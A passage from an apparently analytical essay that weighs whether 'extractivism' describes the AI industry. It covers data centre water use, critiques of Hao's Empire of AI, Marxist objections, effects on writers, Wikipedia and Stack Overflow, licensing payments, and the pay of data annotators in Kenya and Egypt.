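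Tubaro's explanation, cost-shifting, covers more of the chain. The buyer pays less than the full cost of an input because the people who bear the rest cannot refuse or set a price. Those people include the mine's neighbours, the Madagascan parents and the people of Maconí, if their water really went to data centres. They include authors only if copying their work costs them something.

It might also describe the regions that host data centres. Crawford says that companies build wherever governments offer tax breaks and priority access to electricity and water, so a government that regulates may lose the investment to a neighbour. Otero Verzier recalls in Harvard Design Magazine that people in Chile feared a national plan for data centres would drive companies to Argentina or Mexico. The plan came out in 2025 and the companies stayed, because they also valued the country's stability. She calls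 the plan very fragile, and one country over about a year is little evidence, but governments may have more room to bargain than they think.

Cost-shifting is therefore the most plausible common mechanism, but it isn't special to AI. Clothing, palm oil and phones reach rich countries in much the same way. Tubaro would probably agree, since she describes AI as perpetuating existing inequalities. On this reading, "AI is extractive" is mostly a claim about world trade, in which the AI industry has become a large and fast-growing buyer.

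Tubaro favours supply-chain laws like those in France and Germany, as do Muldoon and colleagues. These laws make large companies responsible for labour conditions in their supply chains, with varying environmental duties, whatever the companies sell. Applied to AI developers, they could reach mines and annotation firms. But Germany's law covers only companies with at least 1,000 employees, and AI developers can have few employees for their value. OpenAI had about 1,200 in 2024. The laws also wouldn't help a blogger whose posts a crawler copied, because there is no supplier to inspect, or a village whose water a state government diverted.

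## The case that the frame overstates or misdescribes the harms

Most people who argue about extending extractivism to AI agree that the industry does serious harm but disagree about what to call it. The American blogger Andy Masley, in *The AI water issue is fake*, doubts that its water use is harmful. By his calculation, all US data centres consumed about 0.2% of the country's fresh water in 2023, including the water that power stations evaporated to supply their electricity. Most of those data centres were running the ordinary internet, not AI.

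Masley thinks people misjudge such figures because they compare an industry with a household. Millions of gallons sound frightening next to a bathtub, but farms and factories also use millions of gallons. Bateman and Masley (2026) discuss cotton as an example in the Carnegie Endowment podcast *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually*. Growing enough for one pair of jeans uses vastly more water than one person's questions to a chatbot, yet few shoppers worry about it. Masley accepts that a data centre can strain a local water system, as a car factory can, and that towns should plan for it, but he objects to singling data centres out.

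Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, criticises a chapter of Hao's *Empire of AI* that describes torture and plunder under colonialism and then presents a Google data centre in Chile as a continuation of it. He thinks the comparison is misleading. Hao (2025) has since corrected a figure in that chapter that was wrong by a factor of a thousand, and a global projection that confused water withdrawal with consumption. But as The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water* points out, she kept the chapter's main argument.

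Some Marxists are also uneasy about colonial comparisons. Saha reports in *Theorising Digital Dispossession* that the media theorist Christian Fuchs objects to calling the Cambridge Analytica scandal colonialism while enslaved children in Congo still dig minerals for computers. In that scandal, a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. His objection supports Masley's view of data centres, though it suggests that some of the mines deserve the comparison.

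Hao replied to Masley that most of his criticisms came down to "philosophical differences". She presumably means that she cares more about who controls the water and who profits from it than about how many litres a building uses. She concedes that AI companies don't use the old empires' open violence, which answers the charge that she equates the two. But a reader who has just finished several pages on torture will find it hard to keep that distinction in mind, and an argument about control doesn't need a comparison of water use.

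A national average also hides regional differences, since water in Lake Michigan doesn't help a family in Arizona. Ren (2026), in *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers*, a presentation to Vermont's legislature, notes that cooling water comes mainly from public water systems and that each project needs its own evaluation. Masley's percentage also combines cooling water with power-station water. Gianluca Guidi and Francesca Dominici at Harvard treat these as separate problems because a data centre often gets its electricity from somewhere else, according to the Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026).

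Masley has looked at American counties with many data centres and found only one, Newton County in Georgia, where their normal operation seems to have helped push up water costs. This is useful evidence against claims of widespread harm in the United States. But he admits that he knows less about other countries, and extractivism is mostly a theory about other countries. The argument also doesn't apply to electricity, where he speaks of "very real problems". Ren cites a projection that data centres will use between 6.7% and 12% of American electricity in 2028.

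### Willing sellers

Calling something "extracted" suggests that somebody else has lost it. The Algorithmic Bridge accuses critics of zero-sum thinking, the belief that every gallon a data centre uses is stolen from a thirsty person. Economists usually expect both sides to gain from a trade, because neither would otherwise agree to it.

Suppose a graduate in Antananarivo, the capital of Madagascar, can earn $3 a day in a shop or $5 a day labelling images for a French start-up, and a day's labels are worth $30 to the start-up. (These numbers are invented.) If she takes the job, she gains $2 a day and the start-up gains $25. Anyone who stopped the deal to protect her would make her poorer. The same reasoning applies to a country that has more lithium than it can use and needs foreign currency.

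Governments often act on this reasoning. According to Tubaro, Madagascar's mining code gives foreign investors favourable tax treatment and free access to foreign exchange. The country has also set up free-trade zones and become the second-largest provider of computing services in French-speaking Africa. Tubaro counts dollars and mining infrastructure among Argentina's gains. Masley describes data centres abroad as part of "a simple trade" in which a country gives up some water for taxable industry. He thinks the trade can be especially good in dry places, because data centres, though they provide few jobs, pay far more tax per gallon of water than golf courses.

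This is a serious objection. To answer it, critics have to show that the seller had no real choice, that the price left out a cost, or that a better deal was available. It isn't enough to point out that the foreign company earns more.

Scraped text is the easiest case for defenders of the extractivism frame, because developers copied most of it without offering the writers a trade they could accept or refuse.

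Governments and companies do make deals over minerals and data centres, but the people who bear the costs may not know the terms. Masley quotes Hao's account of a data centre that Google proposed in Uruguay. The environment ministry refused to give Daniel Pena, a sociology researcher, the figures for the data centre's water use, saying they were proprietary. He sued under a clause about water in the constitution and won in March 2023. The figures came out shortly before salt water began to run from many taps in Montevideo, and thousands of people protested. By the end of that year Google had switched to a cooling system that uses no water and cut the facility to a third of its planned size.

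Masley thinks the original figure was a ceiling that Google would rarely have reached, and that the data centre would have used a tiny share of the city's supply. He may be right, but Uruguayans couldn't check this while the ministry kept the figure secret. Consent given without such information is weak evidence that a deal is good for the people it affects. Madagascar has a similar problem on a larger scale. Tubaro cites research finding that almost half the population doesn't know how much mineral wealth the country has, so many voters can't judge whether their government is selling it for a fair price.

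The Uruguayan case also suggests that a better deal was available, at least for anyone who cared mainly about water, though the smaller data centre would presumably pay less tax. In the Antananarivo example, any wage between $3 and $30 leaves both sides better off, and the theory of trade doesn't determine which of these wages is fair. The wage depends on bargaining power, and the graduate has little because the local job market is stagnant and annotation firms compete hard for contracts. But if she held out for $20, the start-up might well send the work to another country, so critics who say she deserves more should also explain how she could get it.

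### Exploitation or extraction

Marxists have the opposite complaint. They think the trouble with capitalism lies in deals that both sides accept, and that the word "extractivism", because it suggests taking things, draws attention away from those deals.

The distinction they rely on goes back to an argument about feudalism. A feudal lord's peasants had their own tools and animals and could feed themselves, so he had to take part of the harvest by law, custom or threat. Morozov, in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, calls this expropriation. Workers under capitalism have no such means of living and need a wage, so an employer can pay them less than their work is worth and keep the difference without threatening anybody. This is exploitation in Marx's sense. If the graduate's labels are worth $30 after other costs and she earns $5, the other $25 is surplus value. She has already consented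 to this arrangement, so asking for her consent wouldn't change it.

Saha, a sociologist in Athens, argues that Couldry and Mejias's theory of data colonialism gives too little attention to labour because it treats people's lives as a territory and data as a raw material. Oil in the ground isn't yet a commodity, in Saha's view, and the value of a barrel can't be explained without counting the work that went into it. Saha adds that the theory also gets colonial history wrong, and cites Shannon Speed, who points out that colonisers in Latin America took people's land through forced-labour systems such as the *encomienda*, so the theft of land can't be understood apart from labour.

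Saha proposes "accumulation by digital dispossession" instead. When someone likes a video of a trip to New York, the platform uses the like to recommend flights and more travel videos. On this view, the like is a small piece of unpaid work, and the recommendation system accumulates many such pieces. But liking a video barely counts as work, and "dispossession", like "extraction", implies taking. Saha also wrote that large language models lacked any practical applicability, which is plainly wrong now.

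Morozov's criticism is more damaging, partly because he had helped popularise the phrase "data extractivism". In 2022 he attacked Shoshana Zuboff, whose book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* argues that Google dispossesses users of their experience. He mocked this view as "user-ism", the belief that a company's profits must come mostly from its users' data.

Morozov's evidence is a comparison of Google with Spotify. Both companies give away a service, collect a great deal of data and sell advertising, but in 2020 Spotify lost $810 million while Google's parent company earned $41 billion. Spotify has to pay for its music, and spent $10 billion on licences between 2006 and 2018. Google doesn't pay publishers in the same way, if at all, for the pages it indexes. Morozov concludes that free indexing explains Google's profits much better than user data does. However, two companies are a small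 sample, and Google, unlike Spotify, also dominates the market for search advertising.

If Morozov is right, his argument weakens the claim that companies grow rich by recording their users, but strengthens some AI critics' claim that companies grow rich on the unpaid work of writers and publishers. He calls free indexing the "original sin" of Google's business model, and a developer that trains on crawled web pages also depends on material it mostly hasn't paid for.

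He also complicates the idea that AI profits come from underpaid annotators. In Marx's theory, a firm with no workers, such as an automated car wash, would still earn a profit by drawing on surplus value from the rest of the economy. A developer's profits therefore don't show that it exploited its own data workers.

The French economist Cédric Durand (2025), in *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?*, defends the language of taking. He thinks the large technology companies increasingly live on rent, which is income from controlling something that other people need. Morozov quotes the standard example of a waterfall's owner, who charges for its use without doing any work. He objects that the technology companies, unlike idle landlords, spend enormous sums on research and equipment. Durand answers that feudal lords spent heavily on castles. He sees data centres and cloud marketplaces as equipment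 for capturing other firms' data and activity, and he thinks the tribute they charge holds back investment elsewhere.

To support this, he shows that private investment in Europe, Britain and the United States collapsed after the financial crisis of 2008 and never fully recovered, and that productivity growth has slowed since the 1990s. But he admits that inequality, finance and government policy also affect both. His figures also stop in 2024, so they provide little evidence about AI.

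The best reply to the Marxist objection is that the concept of exploitation leaves out people who have no employer to exploit them, such as villagers near a mine or novelists. Morozov largely concedes this at the end of his essay, where he accepts that expropriation has always been part of capitalism and quotes the historian Jason Moore's image of islands of commodity production that live off "oceans" of cheap nature. He therefore thinks capitalism needs no new name.

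Others share the critics' aims but think a focus on AI is a distraction. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that treating AI as a single scapegoat hides the causes of the damage, including colonialism and the exploitation of labour. It recommends antitrust law and stronger protection for workers and consumers. Many critics of extractivism would back these measures, just as Gudynas would support a privacy law without calling data a natural resource.

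### What users in poorer countries want

Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist at Utrecht University, objects to the role that extractivism assigns to people in poorer countries. *From pessimism to promise* (Arora, 2024) draws on fieldwork with young people in Brazil, India, Bangladesh and Nigeria, and argues that the West suffers from "pessimism paralysis" about technology while people elsewhere, including most of the world's young, are hopeful. *The privilege of pessimism* (Arora, 2025) says that cheap phones and data plans offer them a little more freedom to enjoy themselves and work out who they want to be, despite the risk of surveillance.

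Payal Arora thinks this hope is reasonable. She told the Rockefeller Foundation that people who face a failing climate or an oppressive government need tools now, and that "pessimism is a privilege for those who can afford to live in despair." A summary of the podcast *Digital Optimism with Payal Arora* says she considers the preoccupation with corporate extraction part of that privilege.

A lot of writing about data leaves out people's reasons for being online. A theory that describes a teenager in Lagos as a deposit of data misses that she may be learning to code with a chatbot or talking to friends her parents disapprove of. She might also be much worse off if the companies ignored her, as speakers of most African languages know from their experience with voice assistants.

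The charge of privilege is weaker against extractivism itself, which Latin Americans developed to describe what was happening to their own countries. *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (2026) finds concern in Africa and Latin America that AI may repeat colonial patterns of resource extraction and dependency. It reports that South African policy increasingly aims to protect local data and make sure the local economy benefits from AI. Arora herself calls fears about new technology legitimate. She also says people are hopeful because they have no other choice, which partly supports the critics, since hope of that kind isn't good evidence that people are getting a fair deal.

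Users and suppliers are also often different people. A student in Nairobi who likes a chatbot can't speak for somebody who lives next to a cobalt mine. The Lickan Antay activists are evidence for both sides, since Arora might have predicted their lack of interest in data but not their opposition to the lithium mines.

### One job, five descriptions

Much of the disagreement is about which word to use, so it helps to apply the rival words to a single case, the hypothetical graduate in Antananarivo. She earns $5 a day for labels worth $30 and, like many real annotators there, lives with her parents because she can't afford rent.

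| Description | What it picks out | What somebody would have to find out | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Externality | Her parents bear part of the cost of the labels | Whether they would have housed her anyway | A wage she can live on |
| Exploitation (Marx) | The start-up keeps most of what her work adds | What the labels are really worth | Unions or worker ownership |
| Rent | Some firm in the chain charges for control of what others need | Which firm earns more than competition would allow | Competition law |
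| Footprint | French AI relies on badly paid work abroad | Hours, pay and place of work for each client | Disclosure by the buyer |
| Expanded extractivism | Capital profits from an education and a home that it didn't provide | Who paid for these, and who gained | Less dependence on foreign buyers |

Several rows can be true at once, but their remedies differ. A start-up that pays its annotators badly can still be losing money while its cloud provider and chip supplier do well, so the rent may be going to a different company. Breaking up the cloud provider would probably help the start-up before it helped the graduate. A footprint only describes what is happening and where, without implying that anyone is at fault, which is why Tubaro could use it without settling the argument about extraction.

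The line between exploitation and extraction also depends on the definition used. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a paper about how researchers test AI systems, defines exploitation as a pattern that turns burdens and risks "borne by (or extracted from)" some people into benefits for others. That would cover the graduate, her parents, the novelist and probably the village near the mine. This definition avoids the Marxist objection because it is so broad that extraction becomes one form of exploitation.

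Externality is the easiest of the five terms to test, and it best describes the parents' position. Extractivism adds history, since the graduate works for a firm in the former colonial power and her country also exports its nickel and cobalt for others to process. The other four terms would apply equally well if she lived in Marseille. The history is worth knowing, but it doesn't show how to raise her pay. If the start-up moved the work to France and paid a French wage, her parents would no longer subsidise it and the extractivist pattern would disappear, though Marxists would still find exploitation there. She would lose the job and go back to earning $3 a day in the shop.

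## Does training on people's data deprive them of anything?

A novelist still has her novel after a crawler copies it, whereas ore can be mined only once. Anyone who calls training on text "extraction" therefore has to name something else the novelist loses and show that the copying caused the loss.

An essay on "LLM extractivism" in Bot Populi, written for a project of IT for Change, lists five possible harms from large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. According to the essay, developers use cultural work without consent, credit or any benefit to its makers (appropriation), strip the work of its context (disembedding), and sell output that competes with the same people (commodification). Money and power collect in a few firms (concentration), and human expression becomes more uniform (homogenization). Few people dispute that developers used most of the work without asking,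 but it is harder to establish what the makers lost as a result.

Economics gives some reason to doubt that training on people's data deprives them of anything, because text and data are non-rival, meaning that one person's use doesn't prevent another's. Jones and Tonetti (2019) argue in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* that this creates gains from sharing data widely. For example, if every developer of software for spotting skin cancer could use every hospital's images, patients everywhere would gain.

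In their model, each mile that customers drive produces data that makes cars better. If the car makers own this data, they use all of it themselves, which is more than their customers would like. But they sell only 13% of it to other firms, because a rival that learned from it might put them out of business. If the customers own the data, they sell 49%, close to the 56% that would be best for everybody after allowing for the loss of privacy. People are then more than 99% as well off as they could be, compared with 93% when firms own the data. If the government outlaws sales of data, the figure falls to about 40%. These numbers are illustrations based on assumed values and don't describe any real economy.

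Locking data up is thus the worst policy in the model, which is a reason for caution about banning training. But the result doesn't transfer well to novels. People drive whether or not anyone records it, while a novel takes years to write, and its author may not write another if the first earns nothing. Like the car makers, she may also face competition from whoever buys her data. Jones and Tonetti treat the fear of competition as an obstacle to efficient sharing, but for her the competition threatens her living.

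### Income

Translators lost work to machines before chatbots existed. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States with different uptake of Google Translate after 2010, and found that higher use was associated with lower employment of translators. An instrumental variable, a statistical method for separating cause from coincidence, supported the finding. Translators' share of American employment has since fallen almost 20% from its peak, according to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*. Generative AI can't explain the early part of this decline, but Google Translate also learned from human translators' work, so the early losses fit the critics' argument too.

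Freelance platforms show a quicker effect. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, job posts on one leading platform for writing and coding that software could automate fell 21% relative to posts for manual-intensive work. Posts for image creation fell 17% after image generators arrived. Both figures come from a study by Demirci and others, summarised in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026). The comparison with manual-intensive work should rule out a general slump in freelancing as the cause, but not a slump that mainly hit desk work. Top-rated freelancers fared no better than the rest, according to *From Producing to Validating* (2026). But the effects differ by occupation, and *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, concludes that some technical workers gained.

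*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 14,419 self-published genre novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. It ran the full text of each book through an AI-writing detector and matched the results with daily sales. Books with more than a quarter AI text made up 20% of the titles but earned only 11.3% of the revenue. Books with no detected AI text also earned less over time, with revenue per title in the first three months on sale falling in seven of eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases.

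The study's most striking figures exaggerate the growth in new releases. The catalogue grew 38-fold while quarterly revenue grew about ninefold, but the catalogue counts every sampled book since the start of 2023, so it would have been 13 times larger by early 2026 even if the rate of new releases had stayed constant. The comparison of launch periods avoids this problem, though a general slump in self-published fiction could also explain the fall. One piece of evidence against a general slump is that earnings of human-written books rose 35% in fantasy, supernatural and horror, the genre cluster that AI text reached last and least. But that is only one of eight clusters, and Chakrabarty and colleagues call their comparisons associational. They also note that readers may benefit from more choice and lower prices.

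Even a proven loss of income would not show that copying caused it. A developer that trained only on books whose copyright had expired might still flood the market for thrillers, though perhaps less successfully. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested part of the link between copying and lost income. They asked trained writers and three then-leading chatbots to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of prize-winning authors. Readers with the same training as the writers strongly preferred the human passages. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one at a time. After this, the trained readers preferred the AI passage for quality about 58% of the time, and college-educated general readers did so about 70% of the time. The extra training and the AI's writing cost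 a median of $81 per author.

So having an author's books helps a machine imitate that author. But the passages were short and the human competitors were also imitators, so the experiment doesn't show whether readers would choose a machine's imitation over Margaret Atwood's own books. A general-purpose model is also different because it would be practically as good if it lost any one novelist's books but much worse if it lost them all. If this kind of copying harms writers, it harms them as a group, and no single writer can identify the damage that her own book did.

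### Visits and contributions

In May 2024 Google began showing everyone in the United States AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, above some search results. Germany and France didn't get the feature by default until 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses this delay to estimate the feature's effect. It compares search visits to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with visits to the German and, separately, French versions of the same articles from December 2023 to December 2024. English visits fell 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French, or roughly 100 million visits a month.

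Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on people who saw an Overview is probably larger than the measured effect. But if Americans were quicker than Germans to ask a chatbot instead of searching, the comparison would wrongly count that shift as an effect of the Overviews. Google disputes the use of search referrals as a measure, as Southern reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (2026).

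According to the Pew Research Center, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views fell roughly 8% from the same months of 2024. Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* reports that the figure depends on a revised method for telling people from bots, and that the foundation blames social platforms as well as AI.

Wikipedia carries no advertisements, so it loses no advertising revenue when it loses a visit. Lost visits matter if fewer readers donate or edit, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite an earlier study that found only weak evidence of reduced editing after ChatGPT's launch. Reddit gained comments after exposure to Google's AI Overviews, perhaps because Google cites it so often.

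Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, is a clearer case. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies which found that the number of questions fell sharply after ChatGPT's release. A programmer who asks a chatbot instead often gets a faster answer, but nobody else can look it up later. The public archive grows more slowly, even though nobody has removed anything from it. Training on the archive probably contributed to the decline, since a model trained without the old answers would presumably give worse new ones.

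Song and colleagues' own study is about volunteers who used the technology for their own purposes. An editor of Korean Wikipedia built WikiVault, a tool that uses a language model mainly to translate English articles. Only 55 editors used it in its first ten months, but it accounted for 11.1% of new articles and 27.0% of added content. This was a large gain for an edition short of volunteers. The result also fits the charge of homogenization, because the translations carried over English Wikipedia's choices about what to cover and how, though translation by hand would have done the same more slowly. The editors couldn't review everything and eventually limited the tool's use.

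Crawlers do use up one resource, server capacity. Khattar and Kostakis (2026) report in *Mining the commons* that the bandwidth Wikimedia spends on multimedia downloads has risen 50% since January 2024, and that scraper bots cause 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic. Small donations from readers have long paid for those servers. This is the most literal form of extraction in the process and probably the easiest to fix, since the companies running the crawlers could pay for the capacity they use.

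### Access

Website owners can respond by shutting crawlers out. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025) observe in *The Economics of AI Training Data* that restrictions on crawling have made data effectively excludable, meaning its owners can keep people out. Those who lose access include researchers, archivists and small developers who did nothing to provoke the restrictions. These closures resemble the hoarding in Jones and Tonetti's model. They also help the largest AI companies, because a site that closes to everyone and then sells access will find more buyers among companies like Google than among universities. The harm from the closures is far less clear than the fall in visits.

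### Control

Although copying a novel leaves it intact, copying a secret destroys its secrecy, so non-rivalry gives no reassurance about knowledge that people share only with those entitled to it. Michael Sherbert, an Algonquin researcher at Queen's University in Canada, says in Axios' *AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism* that Indigenous peoples keep some knowledge private on purpose. He thinks AI companies racing Chinese rivals avoid consulting communities because it takes time. According to an article in the Green European Journal, the Indigenous Protocol and AI Working Group has a principle that nobody should reproduce ceremonial stories outside their ritual setting. If a model retells such a story to anyone who asks, the community has lost control over who hears it, even if every elder still knows it.

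Disembedding is easiest to recognise in this case, because the setting is part of what the story means. The evidence is testimony rather than measurement, however. For example, First Nations artists in Australia say that AI tools remix their designs. Much of this material also reached the public long ago through anthropologists, museums and tourist shops, so crawlers often spread an earlier breach more widely. Many traditions are missing from training data because people pass them on by word of mouth. Bot Populi calls the usual response to such gaps "extractive inclusion", in which developers scrape a community's material to represent the community better but give it no say in the result.

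### Who has been paid

Most of the licensing money so far has gone to companies that hold other people's work. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list News Corp's deal with OpenAI, worth over $250 million across five years, and Reddit's with Google, at $60 million a year. News Corp's journalists and Reddit's users receive nothing directly. Of 24 major deals, only seven pay the original creators. HarperCollins splits $5,000 per book equally with the author, and *Le Monde* gives its journalists 25% of the revenue because their union pushed for it. The charge that AI firms concentrate the gains is therefore fair but incomplete, since publishers and platforms also keep much of the money. Wikimedia has signed paid agreements with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and others, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026), but it did not publish the financial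 terms.

American courts have not treated training itself as theft. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), the judge ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, a rule that permits some copying without a licence, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic had downloaded at least seven million of them. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to authors and publishers. The payment was for piracy, so it says little about what training is worth. (Anthropic had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned them and thrown them away. Training did use up those copies, but the company had paid for them.)

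In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge ruled for Meta but accepted that flooding a market with competing books could count against a developer, according to *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026). The writers who sued hadn't provided evidence of this. The Amazon study, co-written by copyright law professor Jane Ginsburg, is an attempt to supply it.

### Dividing the money

Suppose that 100 million people wrote the posts that Google licenses from Reddit. (This is an invented round number.) Their shares would compare with payments for books as follows:

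| Payment | How it is divided | Each share |
|---|---|---|
| Google to Reddit, $60 million a year | Equally among 100 million people | 60 cents |
| The same | Half to the most active million people | $30 |
| The same | Half to the other 99 million | About 30 cents |
| HarperCollins licence, $5,000 per book | Equally between author and publisher | $2,500 |
| Anthropic settlement, $1.5 billion | Among roughly 500,000 books | $3,000 per book, before legal fees |

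For most posters, the payment might be smaller than the cost of sending it. Yet together the posts bring in a large sum, which fits the point Thatcher and his co-authors made about scale. One person's withdrawal would make no difference to Google, but if all 100 million withdrew, there would be nothing to license. Individual payment works better for books because they are few, long and easy to trace to an author. *Dream machine* (2026) describes a start-up, Musical AI, that is trying to calculate how much each song contributes to a model's output, but even a perfect calculation would give most forum posts a value close to zero.

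### Collective remedies

If the value and the harm both arise from combining many people's data, it makes sense to bargain or tax collectively too. *Le Monde*'s journalists show that an existing union can do the bargaining. Data unions try to organise people who have no common employer, and a data trust would have trustees manage members' data and negotiate on their behalf. Both are still small experiments.

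Khattar and Kostakis propose a levy on companies that make heavy commercial use of Wikipedia. They would spend the money on editors and smaller language editions, and cap the share of Wikimedia's budget that any one company provides, so that none gains influence by threatening to leave. A general tax on AI would apply more widely, but *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a tax on profits raises money without giving developers much reason to change how they collect data, while a tax on those who assemble datasets may miss the companies that profit most. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) warns that people may flood contributor funds, which pay for training material, with AI-generated work to claim a larger share.

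Payment can also hasten the displacement it is meant to make up for. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a marketplace, such as a stock-photo site, that sells photographers' pictures alongside an image generator trained on them. If the site doesn't pay for training, it has to keep the weaker photographer's sales alive, or she will withdraw her pictures from the training set. If it must share the generator's revenue, it can raise the price of photographs until nobody buys hers, and she stays on as a supplier of data. Both photographers earn more, but customers are worse off. The model has only two photographers and assumes that they can withdraw their work, which most authors on the open web can't do in practice. But many writers and artists want an audience as well as an income, and a levy would help only with the income.

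For Indigenous communities, the right to refuse may matter more than any payment. In Canada, the First Nations principles of ownership, control, access and possession (OCAP) give communities authority over their data, and Māori and Sámi organisations have similar rules. A share of a levy would do nothing for people who want a story told only in its ceremony. One member's consent isn't enough, because the story belongs to the whole community. These community rules work best when the community holds the only recordings, as Te Hiku Media does with much of its archive. They are much weaker once a story is in a digitised ethnography, where a developer can copy it without learning that the rules exist.

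## Are data workers exploited?

Most novelists got nothing when developers copied their books, but data workers agreed to a wage and receive it. The wage is low by American or French standards, but it may still be more than other local jobs pay. Exploiting workers, in the everyday sense, means taking unfair advantage of their weak position, and an employer can do that even while leaving them better off. In Marx's sense, nearly every employer exploits, so his concept doesn't distinguish good data jobs from bad ones. To judge whether data workers are exploited in the everyday sense, we need to know their pay, their alternatives, what they knew when they signed, and how the work affected them.

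### From the AI company to the worker

AI companies seldom directly hire the people who label images, rank answers or remove violent posts. They may contract with an outsourcing firm, which puts employees in an office under supervisors. Examples include Sama, based in San Francisco with a large office in Nairobi, and Teleperformance, based in Paris. Or they may use a platform, where freelancers take small tasks at piece rates. Some platform workers also go through an intermediary. Egyptians, for example, get access to UHRS, Microsoft's own system, through companies such as Clickworker. In *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025), one of these workers says that Clickworker holds the money for 39 days and then sends it to PayPal, where it waits until the start of the next month.

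Tubaro explains how this arrangement holds pay down. The AI company benefits from the work without setting wages or managing anyone, the contractors compete on price, and the workers have no claim on the profits they help make. A contractor can blame low pay on its client's budget, and the client can point out that it doesn't employ the workers.

The best-known case is from 2023, when *Time* magazine reported that Kenyans at Sama had read and labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help OpenAI make ChatGPT safer. They took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, or 11% to 16% of the $12.50 hourly fee in OpenAI's contract with Sama. Sama replied that the fee also covered offices, benefits, team leaders and quality checkers. Without Sama's accounts, nobody can tell how much more it could have paid, but covering the cost of doubling even the $2 wage would have raised OpenAI's bill by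 16%.

### What the jobs pay

There is more evidence about Kenya than about any other country. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) reports 134 responses to a questionnaire sent in December 2025 to a messaging channel run by a Kenyan data workers' collective. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) reports 81 responses, gathered with the African Content Moderators Union, 67 of them from people who were out of work at the time. Both teams reached workers through organisations that campaign for them, so workers with complaints are probably overrepresented.

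Documents from the employers avoid that problem. Many moderators never received a copy of their contract, so Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, used European privacy law to get them. The European Union's data protection regulation entitles people to a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds about them. It can apply to people outside Europe if the organisation is established in Europe or moves their data in or out. Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris, and Sama has an office in the Netherlands. Five former workers, three in Kenya and two in Nigeria, sent requests to the two companies, which first replied that Kenyan law applied. Teleperformance made people use an online form that allowed no follow-up, and at one point sent a broken link. After about four months, four of the five had a contract or a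 letter of appointment. A company can hardly dispute the terms of its own contracts, though five people can't represent an industry.

The Egyptian study covers platform workers instead of office staff, with between 600 and 700 answers to most questions about pay and background.

| Group | Pay | Local comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan data workers, December 2025 | Most often $200–300 a month | Average wage of $540 a month |
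| Members and contacts of the moderators' union | Most often $251–500 a month | Average wage of $590 a month |
| Two Teleperformance contracts | About $230 and $280 a month | As above |
| Two Sama contracts | About $460 a month, with allowance | As above |
| Egyptian platform workers | $1.22 an hour, $59 a month | Average of $1.01 an hour; minimum wage of about $147 a month |

Evidence from other regions is patchier and is more about conditions than pay. In Latin America, besides Argentina, Tubaro names Venezuela as a place where low labour costs attract buyers. In South Asia, some women work in secret on cheap devices because their families disapprove, according to *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation research. The review also reports that about 60% of potential workers in emerging economies have only a smartphone, which can't be used for most tasks. *Ghostcrafting AI* (2025),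 a study of platform workers in Bangladesh, describes people who learn the trade from one another because nobody trains them. In 2023, the *Washington Post* interviewed 36 freelancers in the Philippines who had worked for Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI. All but two said that the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for their work.

### Do the jobs beat the alternatives?

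One of the Teleperformance contracts offered 30,000 Kenyan shillings a month, housing included, for a week of at least 45 hours. That is about 154 shillings, or $1.18, an hour. Kenya's 2022 wage order set a minimum of about 15,200 shillings a month for a general labourer in Nairobi, or about 17,500 with the usual 15% for housing. The job paid 1.7 times the legal minimum for unskilled work and about 40% of the national average wage.

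Whether the worker gained depends on what else was available. The contract paid 12,500 shillings a month more than a labourer's job and over 46,000 less than an average job. Compared with unemployment, the whole 30,000 was a gain. Wilson and colleagues cite an unemployment rate of 67% among Kenyans aged 15 to 34, though such figures depend heavily on who counts as unemployed. The average wage mostly reflects established employees in formal jobs, which few people starting out in Nairobi could get. On pay alone, the defenders are probably right that this worker gained.

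Under the contract, however, managers could demand extra hours. Nine unpaid extra hours a week would cut the hourly rate to 128 shillings, and even the largest bonus in the contract, 20% of monthly pay, would only bring it back to 154. Some workers told Tighanimine and colleagues that they met their targets and never received a bonus. In the union's survey, 27 of 61 people had contracts for more than eight hours a day, but 38 of 62 worked that long.

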